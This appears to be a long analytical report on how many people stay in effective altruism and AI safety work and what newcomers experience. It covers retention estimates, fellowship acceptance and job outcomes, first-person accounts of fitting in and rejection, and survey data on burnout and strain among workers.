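He then extended the first figure to a whole career. If 10% of the core leave in the first five years, 7% of the rest in the next five, and 15% of those still there over the following twenty, about 71% remain after thirty years (0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85). Someone with a forty-year career ahead could expect to spend roughly thirty of those years in the movement.

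The last factor covers the most time and isn't based on any data. Nobody had followed any of these groups for longer than nine years, and most members were under 35, so few had reached the age at which people tend to have children or buy houses. If the 7% loss repeated every five years, 63% would remain after thirty years. For the wider group of 2,000, doubling each of Todd's losses gives 0.80 × 0.86 × 0.70, or 48%. A modest change in who counts as the core can therefore change the estimate from most people staying for life to slightly under half.

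Todd made the estimates conditional on the movement continuing in something like its current form. He also warned, two years before FTX collapsed, that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal and that departures might cluster around one.

### Why searching by hand changes the answer

In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism tried to measure retention from its own records. It took 1,091 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and looked for them in its 2021 data on events, courses, donations and forum reading, and in the latest EA Survey, mostly by matching email addresses. It found 56% of them. Among the 129 who had said they worked at an EA organisation, it found 70%. If the rest had all left the movement, almost a third of these employees would have gone within a year.

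A staff member then looked up the 39 missing employees on LinkedIn and on their organisations' websites. Sixteen still had the same job, and five had taken another job in the movement. The staff member knew that eight others were still involved. Three had only been volunteers, and the staff member found no information about one. Only six seemed to have left the movement, which reduced the apparent loss from 30% to 4.7%.

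At 4.7% a year, about 21% would leave over five years, close to Todd's 20% for the top 2,000. The match is weak evidence, because six departures among 129 people are consistent with a five-year rate anywhere from about 8% to 40%. The study also counted anyone still in their job as retained, regardless of how much they still believed in the work.

Such small numbers make it hard to tell whether retention is improving or worsening. The Centre calculated that it would need to track 185 people to notice yearly retention falling from 95% to 90%, a doubling of the drop-out rate. That calculation treats the 95% as exactly known. To compare two cohorts, each with its own sampling error, the Centre would need about 435 people in each. It leaned instead towards counting how many people use its programmes, which is easier but doesn't measure retention.

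### Comparisons with other movements

A loss of 20% over five years is hard to judge without knowing what is normal. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's estimates with records from other movements, including Freedom Summer. Its volunteers, mostly college students, spent the summer of 1964 working for civil rights. They faced severe violence, and several were murdered. About twenty years later, researchers traced the volunteers and people who had applied but withdrawn before the project began.

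| Measure | Volunteers | Implied five-year loss | People who withdrew | Implied five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in any social movement after 20 years | 48% | 17% | 33% | 24% |
| Very involved in the antinuclear movement after 20 years | 11% | 42% | 6% | 51% |
| Active in civil rights soon afterwards, read as a yearly rate | 90% | 41% | 74% | 78% |

Twenty years contain four five-year periods, so the first figure comes from the fourth root of 0.48, which is 0.83, a loss of 17% per period. *Retention in EA* gives 15% instead of 17%, and 88% where the table has 78%, but both look like arithmetic errors.

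The bottom row is also a poor guide because *Retention in EA* treats its 90% as the share who stayed each year, when it is the share who were active at some point in the five years after the project. It therefore implies a loss of only 10% over five years. The antinuclear row counts people as lost if they never took an interest in nuclear weapons or power. The top row is the fairest, and its 17% lies between Todd's 10% and 20% for engaged effective altruists. *Retention in EA* concludes that effective altruism probably keeps people better than Freedom Summer did. The corrected figures show no clear difference, though the standard for staying was easier for the volunteers to meet, since work in any movement counted.

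Both groups had cared enough to apply, but twenty years later those who went were considerably more likely to be active than those who withdrew. The shared experience and the friendships may have kept them involved, as Todd would expect, or those who withdrew may have been less committed from the start.

The other comparisons are rougher. The average vegetarian stays vegetarian for an estimated 3.9 to 7.2 years, which implies that 53–77% give up within five years, a worse rate than Todd's 40% for people who have pledged but do little else. (The comparison's summary table still shows 14–26% for vegetarians, which are yearly rates.) Among the former members of Southern Baptist megachurch youth groups who had been most engaged, 42% no longer reported high involvement, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement. The researcher recruited them through church mailing lists and Facebook groups,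 so the 42% probably leaves out many who had left.

### Growth can hide departures

The Centre reported that its number of users grew by 20–25% in 2025, with growth at every level of involvement. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people exploring effective altruism rose from about 47,000 to 58,000, and the number actively involved from 8,000 to 10,000. The number starting to take substantial steps, such as changing career, rose from 3,900 to 4,900. The number in high-impact jobs rose from about 2,250 to 2,700, although the Centre had to extrapolate the end of the year because its data supply failed in November. It aimed for growth of 10–15% in 2026.

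None of these figures shows how many of the previous year's people came back. The table below uses the group that grew from 3,900 to 4,900 as an example. The departures are invented, and every row gives the same growth of about a quarter.

| Share of the 2024 group missing in 2025 | Stayed | Newcomers | Total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,510 | 1,390 | 4,900 |
| 30% | 2,730 | 2,170 | 4,900 |
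| 50% | 1,950 | 2,950 | 4,900 |

The top row describes a stable community with some new members. In the bottom row, half of last year's people have left and most of the people present are new, which makes lasting friendships much harder. A community can keep growing this way while recruitment keeps up, then shrink fast when it stops.

The Centre sorts people into groups each year using only that year's activity. Someone who attended its main conference in 2024 but only clicked on a newsletter link in 2025 moves from the third group to the first, and none of its figures count this as a loss. That person may have lost interest, or may have skipped the conference to look after a baby.

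Much of the growth came from programmes that the Centre expanded. It ran nine EA Summits, up from three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. Attendance at virtual events more than doubled. But the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%, and the number who both read it heavily and posted or commented did not grow. This looks more like successful recruitment than existing members becoming more active.

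### How many fellows stay in AI safety

AI safety has no equivalent of the EA Survey, so its best-known retention figure comes from a single programme, MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for about twelve weeks. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security.

MATS has used the figure differently at different times. When advertising an earlier cohort, it applied the figure only to people who had finished before 2025, which leaves out recent graduates who might still be looking for work. Ryan Kidd, then co-director of MATS, applied it to all 446 past fellows in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that 80% had gone on to "permanent jobs" in the field, then added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants,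 which most people would not call a permanent job.

In a 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni, or 46% of everyone in its first four cohorts. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up each person's job. The later 80% figure may come from that search, which would make it much more trustworthy.

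MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. It warns that the sample leans heavily towards successful alumni and advises treating the results as an upper limit. The breakdown by cohort is also hard to believe, because it lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations.

A wider check of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes in technical research, policy and journalism also put the share who stay at around 80%. But that estimate came from a quick pass with AI tools and a personal judgement about each job, without a fixed definition of AI safety work. About 4.5% were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Whether they have left AI safety depends on whether one thinks an engineer worried about AI risk does more good than harm at such a company.

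### Getting in

These figures cover people who had already won a place, and most applicants are rejected. MATS once accepted about 15% of applicants, according to Kidd. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, a rate of around 5% (MATS, 2026). Pivotal Research, which runs a similar fellowship, usually accepts about 3%, and Kidd put the acceptance rate for the AI company Anthropic's programme at around 2%.

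Someone who applies to ten programmes, with a 5% chance at each, would have about a 60% chance of being rejected by all ten if the decisions were independent. For most people the chance is higher, because programmes look for similar things and tend to turn down the same applicants. Many people keep trying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about a quarter of one summer's applicants, who had applied before.

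A rejection is weaker evidence about ability than applicants might fear. When MATS compared applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who was admitted but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did. Some of this weakness in prediction is unavoidable, because mentors rate only those who were admitted, and differences among people who passed the same filter are harder to predict. Still, a process this noisy must turn away many people who would have done well.

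People rejected by Harvard or Google can go to another good university or company. Kidd doubts that AI safety has enough second choices, because the whole field employs only 2,000 to 4,000 people full time. He thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who expects powerful AI soon. Even support roles are scarce. MATS, for example, hires about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs.

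Competition for jobs is likely to increase. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40–70%. If the number of applicants grows by 50% a year and the number of jobs by 25%, there will be 73% more applicants per job after three years.

### Whether staying means a stable job

Of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment and 29% were doing independent research. The 49% includes interns, so at most about half had a steady job in the field. One respondent who had spent years applying for AI safety positions wrote that working on short-term grants was "too stressful for me now that I've tried it".

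In 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for a four-month extension. About five months after it ended, MATS reached 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD, and three (17%) had no paid position. Many had hoped for a job at a leading AI company, but MATS found nobody who had planned on that and clearly succeeded. The sample is too small to generalise from, since the true rate of fellows without a paid position could be anywhere from 4% to 41%. But the three without one had been admitted to a selective programme and then selected again for the extension, and MATS called their unemployment a partial failure of its own support.

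By autumn 2026, MATS was offering more than 80% of fellows another six to twelve months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. The pay is decent and the extension is far longer than twelve weeks, but it still has a fixed end date. Other people do more than one programme. Among the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. The second figure is bound to rise, because the sample included people who were still in their fellowships. A second placement can be sensible training for someone changing fields, but it also means that a person can count as retained for two years without ever being hired.

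A simple calculation suggests how common this might be. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were forecast to complete research fellowships in 2026. A field of 3,000 workers growing by 25% adds about 750 posts a year. If 80% of about 2,250 fellows stayed in the field, 1,800 people would be competing with experienced applicants from elsewhere for those 750 posts and any vacancies left by departures. The inputs are rough, and some fellows are students who will return to university. Even so, either most fellowships have much lower retention in the field than MATS, or many of those who stay are living on grants, stipends and further fellowships. The calculation doesn't show whether this insecurity explains much of the distress that people in the field report.

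The job market is very different for the people employers want most. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company could expect around $350,000. Money is often available, but the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 described organisations with too few senior researchers to train junior ones. These organisations therefore hire people who can work almost unsupervised, and rely most on recommendations from trusted people who have worked with the candidate. A fellowship helps a newcomer earn such a recommendation. But the organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the routine work.

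## What newcomers say about fitting in

People's own accounts describe whether they felt relieved or evaluated at their first meeting, which records of how long they stayed can't show. Most of these accounts are posts on the EA Forum, but there are also some interviews and a little academic fieldwork.

The EA Forum's *Community experiences* index lists more than a hundred such posts, about everything from donating a kidney to burning out at a conference. The writers chose to tell their stories, and most write well. A commenter on *I want an ethnography of EA* suspected that people write up what is easy to justify or makes them look good, and play down what is unflattering or hard to explain. Some posts do the opposite, including a popular one from 2022 titled "Unflattering reasons why I'm attracted to EA". Readers' votes then affect which posts newcomers see. A 2019 account of a year of failed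 job applications has 421 points, while a 2024 post by someone who couldn't get any AI safety fellowship or internship has five, and few newcomers will come across it.

Many members never post on the forum. In a June 2024 entry in *James Herbert's Quick takes* (2023), a professional community builder wrote that forum users are only a subset of the community, and asked people put off by what they saw there not to give up on the community. Newcomers' accounts are good evidence that an experience happens and of how it unfolded for one person, but they cannot show how common it is.

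### Finding like-minded people

People often describe joining as a relief. James, who worked with student groups at the Global Challenges Project, had felt distant from other students at university. He thought a lot was wrong with the world, and many of his friends didn't seem to notice or care. He found it inspiring to meet people who took personal responsibility for improving it.

For others the attraction was partly practical. In *There and back again*, LotteG (2024) describes starting a physics degree in 2016 with a strong wish to make the world better and little idea of what jobs existed for someone good at maths. Effective altruism addressed both, and within a few months LotteG was "all in". In *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people*, Lorenz (2023) says the movement can give a student a clear career path, a sense of meaning and a social circle. Few other student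 societies offer all three, though their meetings may look much the same. 34th Street's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived club at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza, students comparing career plans and a president struggling to get his slides on the screen.

A student who joins effective altruism to talk about malaria nets can end up among people who mostly talk about AI. The former member in *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) read Singer's essay in a first philosophy class at 16 or 17 and enjoyed thinking about where people should donate and whether they have to. The interviewee says the movement began that way, "before it became about all this other long-term stuff". In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman argues that the long-term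 agenda was there from the start, and that the movement talked about global poverty to the public and new recruits while its core members talked about AI and existential risk. The two interests certainly mixed early, since MIRI's staff were at the first EA Summit in 2013. But that doesn't show that anyone meant to hide one behind the other, and many members seem to have honestly changed their minds about what mattered most.

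New members can also be hard on their friends. James remembers arguing for effective altruism fervently and badly, and being confused when people disagreed, or agreed and then did nothing. Another member asked an old friend whether he had become more annoying after joining. The friend said he had always been kind of annoying but had become a bit more so, because every conversation about politics ended with the answer that people should do whatever was most effective.

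### Afraid to speak

People can feel unwelcome even when nobody has been unkind to them. Coafos found it embarrassing to post on the EA Forum for the first time, took the feeling as a sign of being unwelcome, and stopped taking part. Nobody had told Coafos that this embarrassment is normal for someone who hasn't yet learned a group's habits. A commenter had a similar experience. The commenter's first attempt earned 20 points from 13 upvoters, and the commenter would probably not have tried again if it had earned only three points.

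We have these two stories because both people came back. Someone who posted once, got three points and left is unlikely to write about it later. The commenter's story also suggests that a little encouragement can be enough to keep a nervous person involved, since upvotes from a few strangers made the difference.

Age can make people hesitate too. A scientist in her thirties, who had two master's degrees and had made a major career change, introduced herself on the forum as an outsider. A woman in her fifties, partway through the introductory course, replied that it was worse for her. She sensed that the many young people around her thought these questions were new and that her experience counted for little, though she felt she had lived by similar principles for years without having a name for them.

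### Accepted as you are, or for being alike

One long-standing member used a distinction from Brené Brown, a writer on belonging who had asked a class of eighth-graders to define it. The students said that people who belong are accepted as they are, while people who fit in are accepted for being like everyone else. The member had experienced both in effective altruism, but fitting in had become a larger part of the experience.

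He blamed this partly on the movement's central habit of ranking. Effective altruists rank charities and careers to put their effort into the best ones, and over time they had started ranking people as well. Recruiters look for the "talented", "promising" and "high-potential", and members hand out jobs, money and attention accordingly. Being judged this way gives members a reason to imitate the people who do well, so they come to share the same vocabulary, economics blogs and meal-replacement drinks, though they may simply have worked out which habits are sensible. But old friends may lose patience with a newcomer who copies these habits to be accepted, which makes the newcomer depend more on the community and feel more pressure to conform.

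A commenter who knew the movement well had never seen this happen. She told her friends about her job as she would about any other, without jargon, and otherwise went hiking or played games with them. Another said he couldn't belong to anything as large as effective altruism, but he did belong to his employer, the group in Bristol and a couple of online circles, where people shared memories and jokes. People in most large movements probably belong to smaller groups in the same way, which fits the 2019 survey's finding that most members have few close ties.

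When Dahlgren wrote *On my relation to effective altruism* as a master's student, she had spent five years reading about effective altruism and a year going to seminars, conferences and retreats, but still didn't know whether she was part of the community. She found the events valuable and the people thoughtful. But she cared mostly about AI safety, hadn't signed the 10% pledge and worried that adopting the label would make her less open-minded. She also disliked how similar everyone was, and quoted a caricature of the average member as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an elite university who thinks space is really cool. The EA Survey's figures partly support the caricature, but a large minority of members don't fit it.

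### The argument over student groups

In May 2022 a critic who had avoided the EA group at university published a long attack on how such groups recruit. The critic already knew and liked many of the ideas, but was put off by the group's offer of a walk with a committee member, who would explain effective altruism and give career advice. Every student society was trying to seem friendly, but to the critic this one seemed to be trying too hard, as student religious groups did.

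The critic's friends had their own reasons for staying away. One went to an introductory talk and sensed that she couldn't be only partly involved, so she didn't join, although she went on to a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. Another took the introductory course and raised objections in the first session, as the organisers had asked. They thanked him but gave no satisfying answer, and they built the following sessions on the claims he had disputed.

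The critic also objected to particular methods. Some organisers read from scripts, and some logged their conversations with students, without asking them, in the kind of database sales teams use. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves could turn a first-year student into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them.

The critic attributed this to groups trying to produce as many "highly engaged" members as they could, because those are easy to count. Suppose two students come to a first session. Bob wants someone to tell him what to do with his life and is persuaded within the hour. Alice has heard plenty of clever arguments from people with strange ideas, so she raises objections and waits to see how the organisers respond. An organiser who needs new members will spend the evening with Bob. If that happens often enough, the movement fills up with people who are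 easily persuaded and loses those most likely to notice its mistakes.

James replied that the pattern was real but the explanation was probably wrong. Most organisers he knew were students with a few hours a week, running small, rather chaotic groups that weren't good at maximising anything. They talked to people who already agreed because it was easier, he said. He wrote that "a patient EA carefully explains ideas, a hurried EA aims to persuade," and recommended that organisers stop thinking it was their job to make someone an effective altruist.

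If a target causes the problem, funders should drop it. If organisers are short of time, funders should give them more help, as James suggested. But the critic had already warned that growth could make things worse, because in a movement that doubles every year, half the members joined within the past year. Some people were running groups only a few months after first hearing of effective altruism. A programme that trained new organisers replied that its minimum of 25 hours' study was only a starting point, that it screened applicants further, and that some excellent organisers had come straight from an introductory course.

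Other replies questioned whether the movement was losing anyone who mattered. One commenter thought the friend who wouldn't join already had the most important traits of an effective altruist, since she cared about doing good, worked on a pressing problem and often asked herself what an effective altruist would do. Another saw little reason for the movement to change its approach just because some eighteen-year-olds had used the word "cult" after a few minutes at a freshers' fair.

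At a fair in Cambridge, people at a stall just past the effective altruism one overheard about ten groups of three call the movement a cult. That is only 1–1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 visitors, but it counts only those who said it aloud as they walked by. Free books seem to have added to the impression, because they reminded some students of free Bibles. Organisers in Boston lend books instead, which is cheaper and doesn't suggest that anyone needs to keep the text.

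Jessica McCurdy, head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues in a set of slides that groups motivate people and help them act on their values. She cites survey data in which university groups came up more often than any other community-building effort. This is decent evidence that groups bring people in, but it doesn't address the critic's objection, because the data leave out the people whom groups put off. The critic suggested reaching some of them cheaply, by offering pizza to students who had dropped out of the introductory course in return for an honest account of why.

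Even students who are glad they joined may have made big decisions early. Lorenz worries about "Sprout EAs", people who got involved at university or even at school and have spent their whole careers in the movement. Around graduation, most people have little money or experience and are unsure what to do next, so they tend to continue with what they know. Lorenz suspects that some would be better off with more distance but forget that they can leave or find it hard to do so.

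A student organiser in Britain has a related complaint, that many people she knows aren't convinced by the case for AI safety but feel obliged to work on it because they have picked up the message that it is objectively the most important problem. She would replace the introductory course with weekly socials and casual conversation, and let people feel free to conclude that effective altruism isn't for them. This might make groups friendlier, but it wouldn't necessarily suit someone like Alice, who came for the argument.

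### Twenty applications

The best-known account of rejection is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which an applicant published under a pseudonym in February 2019. Forum posts from 2026 still link to it. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Over twelve months, they applied for 20 positions and received no offers. All the positions were in longtermism, movement-building or related work such as grantmaking. The post lists every application and the hours spent on it.

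| Outcome | Applications | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 15 | 262 |
| Employer hired nobody or never replied | 2 | 11 |
| Applicant withdrew | 3 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 298 |

The total comes to seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and the applicant thought that searching for jobs and researching visas would roughly double it. Employers paid for some of the time in only four cases. The longest application, to a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours. The applicant seems to have reached the final stage of a multi-stage process five times, so employers evidently took them seriously.

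The applicant found repeated rejection mentally hard and warned that it can cause resentment towards the community. They sometimes felt they were being told that their earlier ideas, such as working for Doctors Without Borders, probably weren't that great, and that the movement badly needed people for more important work. After 20 applications, the message seemed to become "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". The applicant stressed that this was a very inaccurate picture and that nobody had literally said any of it, but they had still come to feel like "a total loser" who would never contribute anything. They thought knowing the odds would have made them choose more carefully and look at other careers sooner.

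Another job-seeker described the same mistake. They had thought a job at a major EA organisation would mean "I have made it now", and because such a job also seemed easy to get, they didn't think anything else was worth trying first. One person who had applied for several such roles later concluded that "EA job" isn't a useful category because the jobs have little in common. They thought people should choose a field and look for suitable roles in it.

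In a comment on the 2019 post, a more successful applicant said he had spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018, about 101 of them on specific applications. He won a place on the same Oxford programme that had rejected the first applicant. He had also flown from Germany to San Francisco for a conference, partly to get career advice, which cost him between 10% and 50% of his available savings. The different results may be due to ability, luck, better contacts or being able to afford the flight.

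*On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) recommends short first-round application forms, with longer tasks only for people who get further. If 200 people each spend three hours on a questionnaire and 10% go through, the 180 who are rejected have spent 540 hours between them. The writer also asks programmes to decide earlier, because many finish choosing in May, when many American students are about to finish the academic year and need to know what they will be doing. The writer doesn't blame their own rejections on these practices.

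### Drifting off and coming back

LotteG committed fully to effective altruism within months of arriving at university, but had almost completely cut ties with the movement by the following summer. Several years later LotteG had an operations job at an EA organisation and friends in the community, and wasn't entirely sure how that had happened. LotteG believes this second involvement is healthy and sustainable only because of the time away. That can't be tested, but the years outside did give LotteG something to compare the movement's advice with. A common suggestion is that graduates should get the most impressive name they can on their CV. LotteG rejected it after watching friends exhaust themselves competing for jobs at places like Google and Goldman Sachs, and now advises graduates to look for work that teaches useful skills.

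One forum commenter pointed out that people who return after time away may have lost their contacts, missed recent debates and forgotten the jargon, so others may not listen to them even when they have learned something useful elsewhere. The commenter suggested a prize for people who bring such experience back.

Other people drift away without any quarrel. *My EA Senescence* (2025), by a long-time member, compares the early movement to the old Royal Society, where one person might demonstrate something about gases and the next might show a lung under a microscope. Each field has since become much deeper. The author considers this progress, but it makes it harder to stay interested in several fields at once. Local meetups have to be introductory because organisers want to bring in new people. The author approves of that, but has little interest in the content or in being charming to strangers.

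### What academic researchers have studied

Researchers can promise anonymity, which may let people speak more freely. They also have to decide who counts as a member and persuade people to let a stranger examine their assumptions.

Students have done most of the fieldwork on members' lives. Dan Artus's dissertation, *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*, which Milan Griffes shared on the forum in 2019, explores how members of the London community relate data and rationality to ethics and empathy. Wiaterek's undergraduate dissertation in social anthropology, *Being an EA*, uses a few cases from the international community to examine what the label means to those who use it. She concluded that effective altruism works as a lifestyle movement, one whose members pursue change largely through how they live. FTX collapsed while she was working on the dissertation, between August 2022 and May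 2023, and she recorded some of the effects on whether people still identified with the movement. She does not generalise from her cases to the whole community.

*Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, an interview-based thesis, looks at how people's values and commitment change over time. It recommends that later researchers recruit more widely, choose a more representative sample and interview people who have left, none of which was done for the thesis. A University of Toronto team is running a larger study. According to Rusconi, one of its undergraduate researchers, the team has held confidential interviews of about an hour with dozens of effective altruists in North America and Western Europe, including staff at major organisations, about how they choose causes and careers. The team then sought people in other regions through the EA Forum. This widens the geographic range but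 again favours people who use the forum.

The peer-reviewed studies deal mostly with institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain a community with shared values and methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes that study as an ethnography and highlights its findings on close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) compares the movement's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argues that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how members justify their giving. These studies help explain why a newcomer without the vocabulary or contacts might struggle, but they weren't designed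 to study how newcomers experience that struggle.

### A summer at Constellation

The most detailed recent account of life inside AI safety is by a former university organiser who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a Bay Area office where people from many of the main AI safety organisations work. He came through the Generator Residency, a temporary programme for people entering or moving within the field. He enjoyed much of his time there and benefited from being around people who shared his concerns, but he also noticed how much he and others were changing.

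A close colleague told one resident that he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of people around him, so closely that someone else could tell whom he had been copying. People everywhere imitate friends and colleagues they admire, but it bothered the resident that he no longer noticed the changes himself. He thought his sense of which careers were reasonable had shifted too.

Work and home overlapped almost completely for some residents. They discussed AI safety over lunch, went home to housemates who worked on AI, and met the same people at events in the evening. One resident arrived well connected and almost certain about making a major life change to join the field, then burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. This person already had trouble separating work from private life and had hardly anywhere to do so in the Bay Area, so workload alone didn't seem to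 explain the burnout.

Several residents were also surprised by poor management. Senior people gave unclear instructions, communicated badly or forgot things that weren't urgent, though some were remarkably effective in a crisis. One resident guesses that a field built around very high stakes rewards people who respond to emergencies and undervalues ordinary follow-through. That is plausible, but many small, fast-growing organisations with inexperienced managers have the same problem even when their work has nothing to do with catastrophe.

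People who join in mid-career are more likely to notice bad management, because they know what a well-run law firm or newsroom is like. They may also find the shared vocabulary and overlapping friendships a little cult-like, though someone who joined at nineteen sees nothing odd in them. And they have more to give up, including a reputation, a city they like and perhaps a partner's job. So besides being convinced that AI is dangerous, they need a role that uses what they spent ten years learning and a move that works for their family.

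All of this is one person's view of one intense summer, and he says other high-pressure fields may produce the same patterns. To find out more, he planned an interview project for autumn 2026 through SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. The interviewers would ask how involvement in AI safety had affected people's relationships with partners, relatives, old friends and former colleagues. They would speak to people on both sides of these relationships.

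People who knew someone before they joined can notice changes that newer friends miss. They can also separate judgements that people in the field tend to treat as one. A mother might accept that AI is dangerous and still think her son was wrong to drop out of university, and a former colleague might respect the cause but consider its organisations amateurish. But the sample will depend on who agrees to take part and which relatives they will introduce, so the worst family rifts may well be missing. If the first ten interviews suggest that these relationships are mostly fine and that spending time with other AI safety people is overwhelmingly helpful, the resident expects to worry less.

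## Surveys and therapists' reports on strain at work

Newcomers' accounts seldom follow anyone several years into the work. Some of the few figures on people already doing it come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tools and runs studies, and his team. The survey asked people working on existential risk, animal welfare, EA community building and similar causes what they find psychologically hard. Greenberg presented the results that July on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, also described what she had heard from a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk.

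### Who took part

Clearer Thinking posted an open call on the EA Forum for anyone who worked, or had worked, on "high-impact problems". Its examples included AI safety, climate change, global health and nuclear risk. The survey was anonymous and took about five minutes, or 10 to 15 with the optional sections. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, as some questions were optional and some people quit partway. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a written summary of the episode, gives a single figure of about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

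The call named psychological challenges as its subject, so self-selection could have biased the results in either direction. Inviting former workers was a sensible precaution against survivorship bias, but those who had stopped reading the forum would not have seen the invitation.

### What they reported

Respondents chose from a list of problems. The last column converts the percentages into people, assuming 80 answers to each question.

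| Problem | Share | People out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 54 |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 48 |
| Burnout | 59% | 47 |
| Guilt | 56% | 45 |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43 |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 26 |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 23 |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 22 |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% | 18 |

Imposter syndrome is a persistent fear of not being good enough and of being found out, despite evidence of competence. It ranked ahead of burnout by about one respondent, so the order of the top five means little. With 80 respondents, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way for the most common problems. But the gap between the top five and the other four is too large to be due to chance.

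The median respondent chose six problems. The nine percentages in the table add up to 408, so the average person chose about four of these nine, and the full list probably included others that many people chose. It is easier to reach six on a long list, and choosing a problem doesn't show how bad it is, since someone who answers emails on Sunday mornings and someone who lies awake until four can both report difficulty switching off.

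Greenberg's team also asked people to describe their difficulties in their own words. About 13% mentioned loneliness or trouble with other people, although at least 32% had chosen one of those problems from the list. Only 9% mentioned fear of death, which 22% had chosen. Greenberg concluded that loneliness usually isn't people's biggest problem, which seems right.

More than half of respondents (52%) said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The 45% figure is hard to interpret because the call for respondents included people who had already left. For example, if 80 people answered and ten were former workers who had all considered leaving, then 26 of the 70 people still in the work (37%) had considered cutting back or leaving. "Considered" could also mean anything from a passing thought to a serious plan.

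One question in Greenberg's survey asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, from "not at all" to "a lot", but gave them no way to say it had helped. A couple of respondents complained about this, saying that hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems and that working on the issue had largely resolved it. Greenberg's results therefore describe the difficulties of the work but can't show whether people are better or worse off for doing it. The EA Survey let people report either improvement or harm, and more reported improvement.

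### Strain without a disorder

Greenberg said that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, though he didn't give a number. Rodriguez found this surprising in people who were thinking of leaving their jobs, and asked whether the questionnaires might have missed something. Greenberg answered that these disorders are particular patterns of suffering, and people can struggle a great deal without having either.

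The criteria in the DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, support him. A person has major depression only if at least five of nine symptoms last for two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Generalised anxiety disorder requires excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for six months, with at least three of six further symptoms such as muscle tension and poor sleep. In both disorders, the symptoms must also cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life.

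A hypothetical researcher checks messages at eleven at night, feels like a fraud in meetings and guilty on holiday, has burned out once, worries about her projects and misses her old friends. She would choose six problems from Greenberg's list, the same number as the median respondent. She might have two of the nine symptoms of depression, excessive guilt and tiredness. Her worry may come and go with deadlines. She has what Rodriguez's summary calls chronic strain, meaning lasting difficulty with rest, boundaries or motivation that falls short of a clinical disorder.

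The period covered may matter too. Screening questionnaires for anxiety and depression usually cover the past two weeks. Greenberg described the 59% who chose burnout as people with "some experience" of it, which could include an episode three years ago. The hopelessness figure is also broad, because his team combined hopelessness and depression in one answer on the grounds that they tend to go together. Someone who has lost hope of sensible AI regulation but isn't depressed could choose it, and so could someone who can't get out of bed.

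A less reassuring explanation is that people with severe depression didn't answer, or had left the field and never saw the survey. That could make disorders look rarer than they are among everyone who has done this work. The people who did answer still reported chronic strain. Greenberg thinks that constant trouble switching off from work can do damage over the years by keeping stress high, though a single survey can't show how many strained people later become ill.

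### Why the figures don't describe AI safety alone

The published results combine respondents from all causes, so they don't show how common strain is among people who work on AI safety. Suppose that 40 of 80 respondents worked on AI safety and that 54 of the 80 (68%) had trouble switching off. Those 54 could include 34 of the AI safety workers (85%) or only 20 (50%). Someone who watches slaughterhouse footage all day may also be distressed for different reasons from someone who tests language models. Even a separate figure for 40 AI safety workers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

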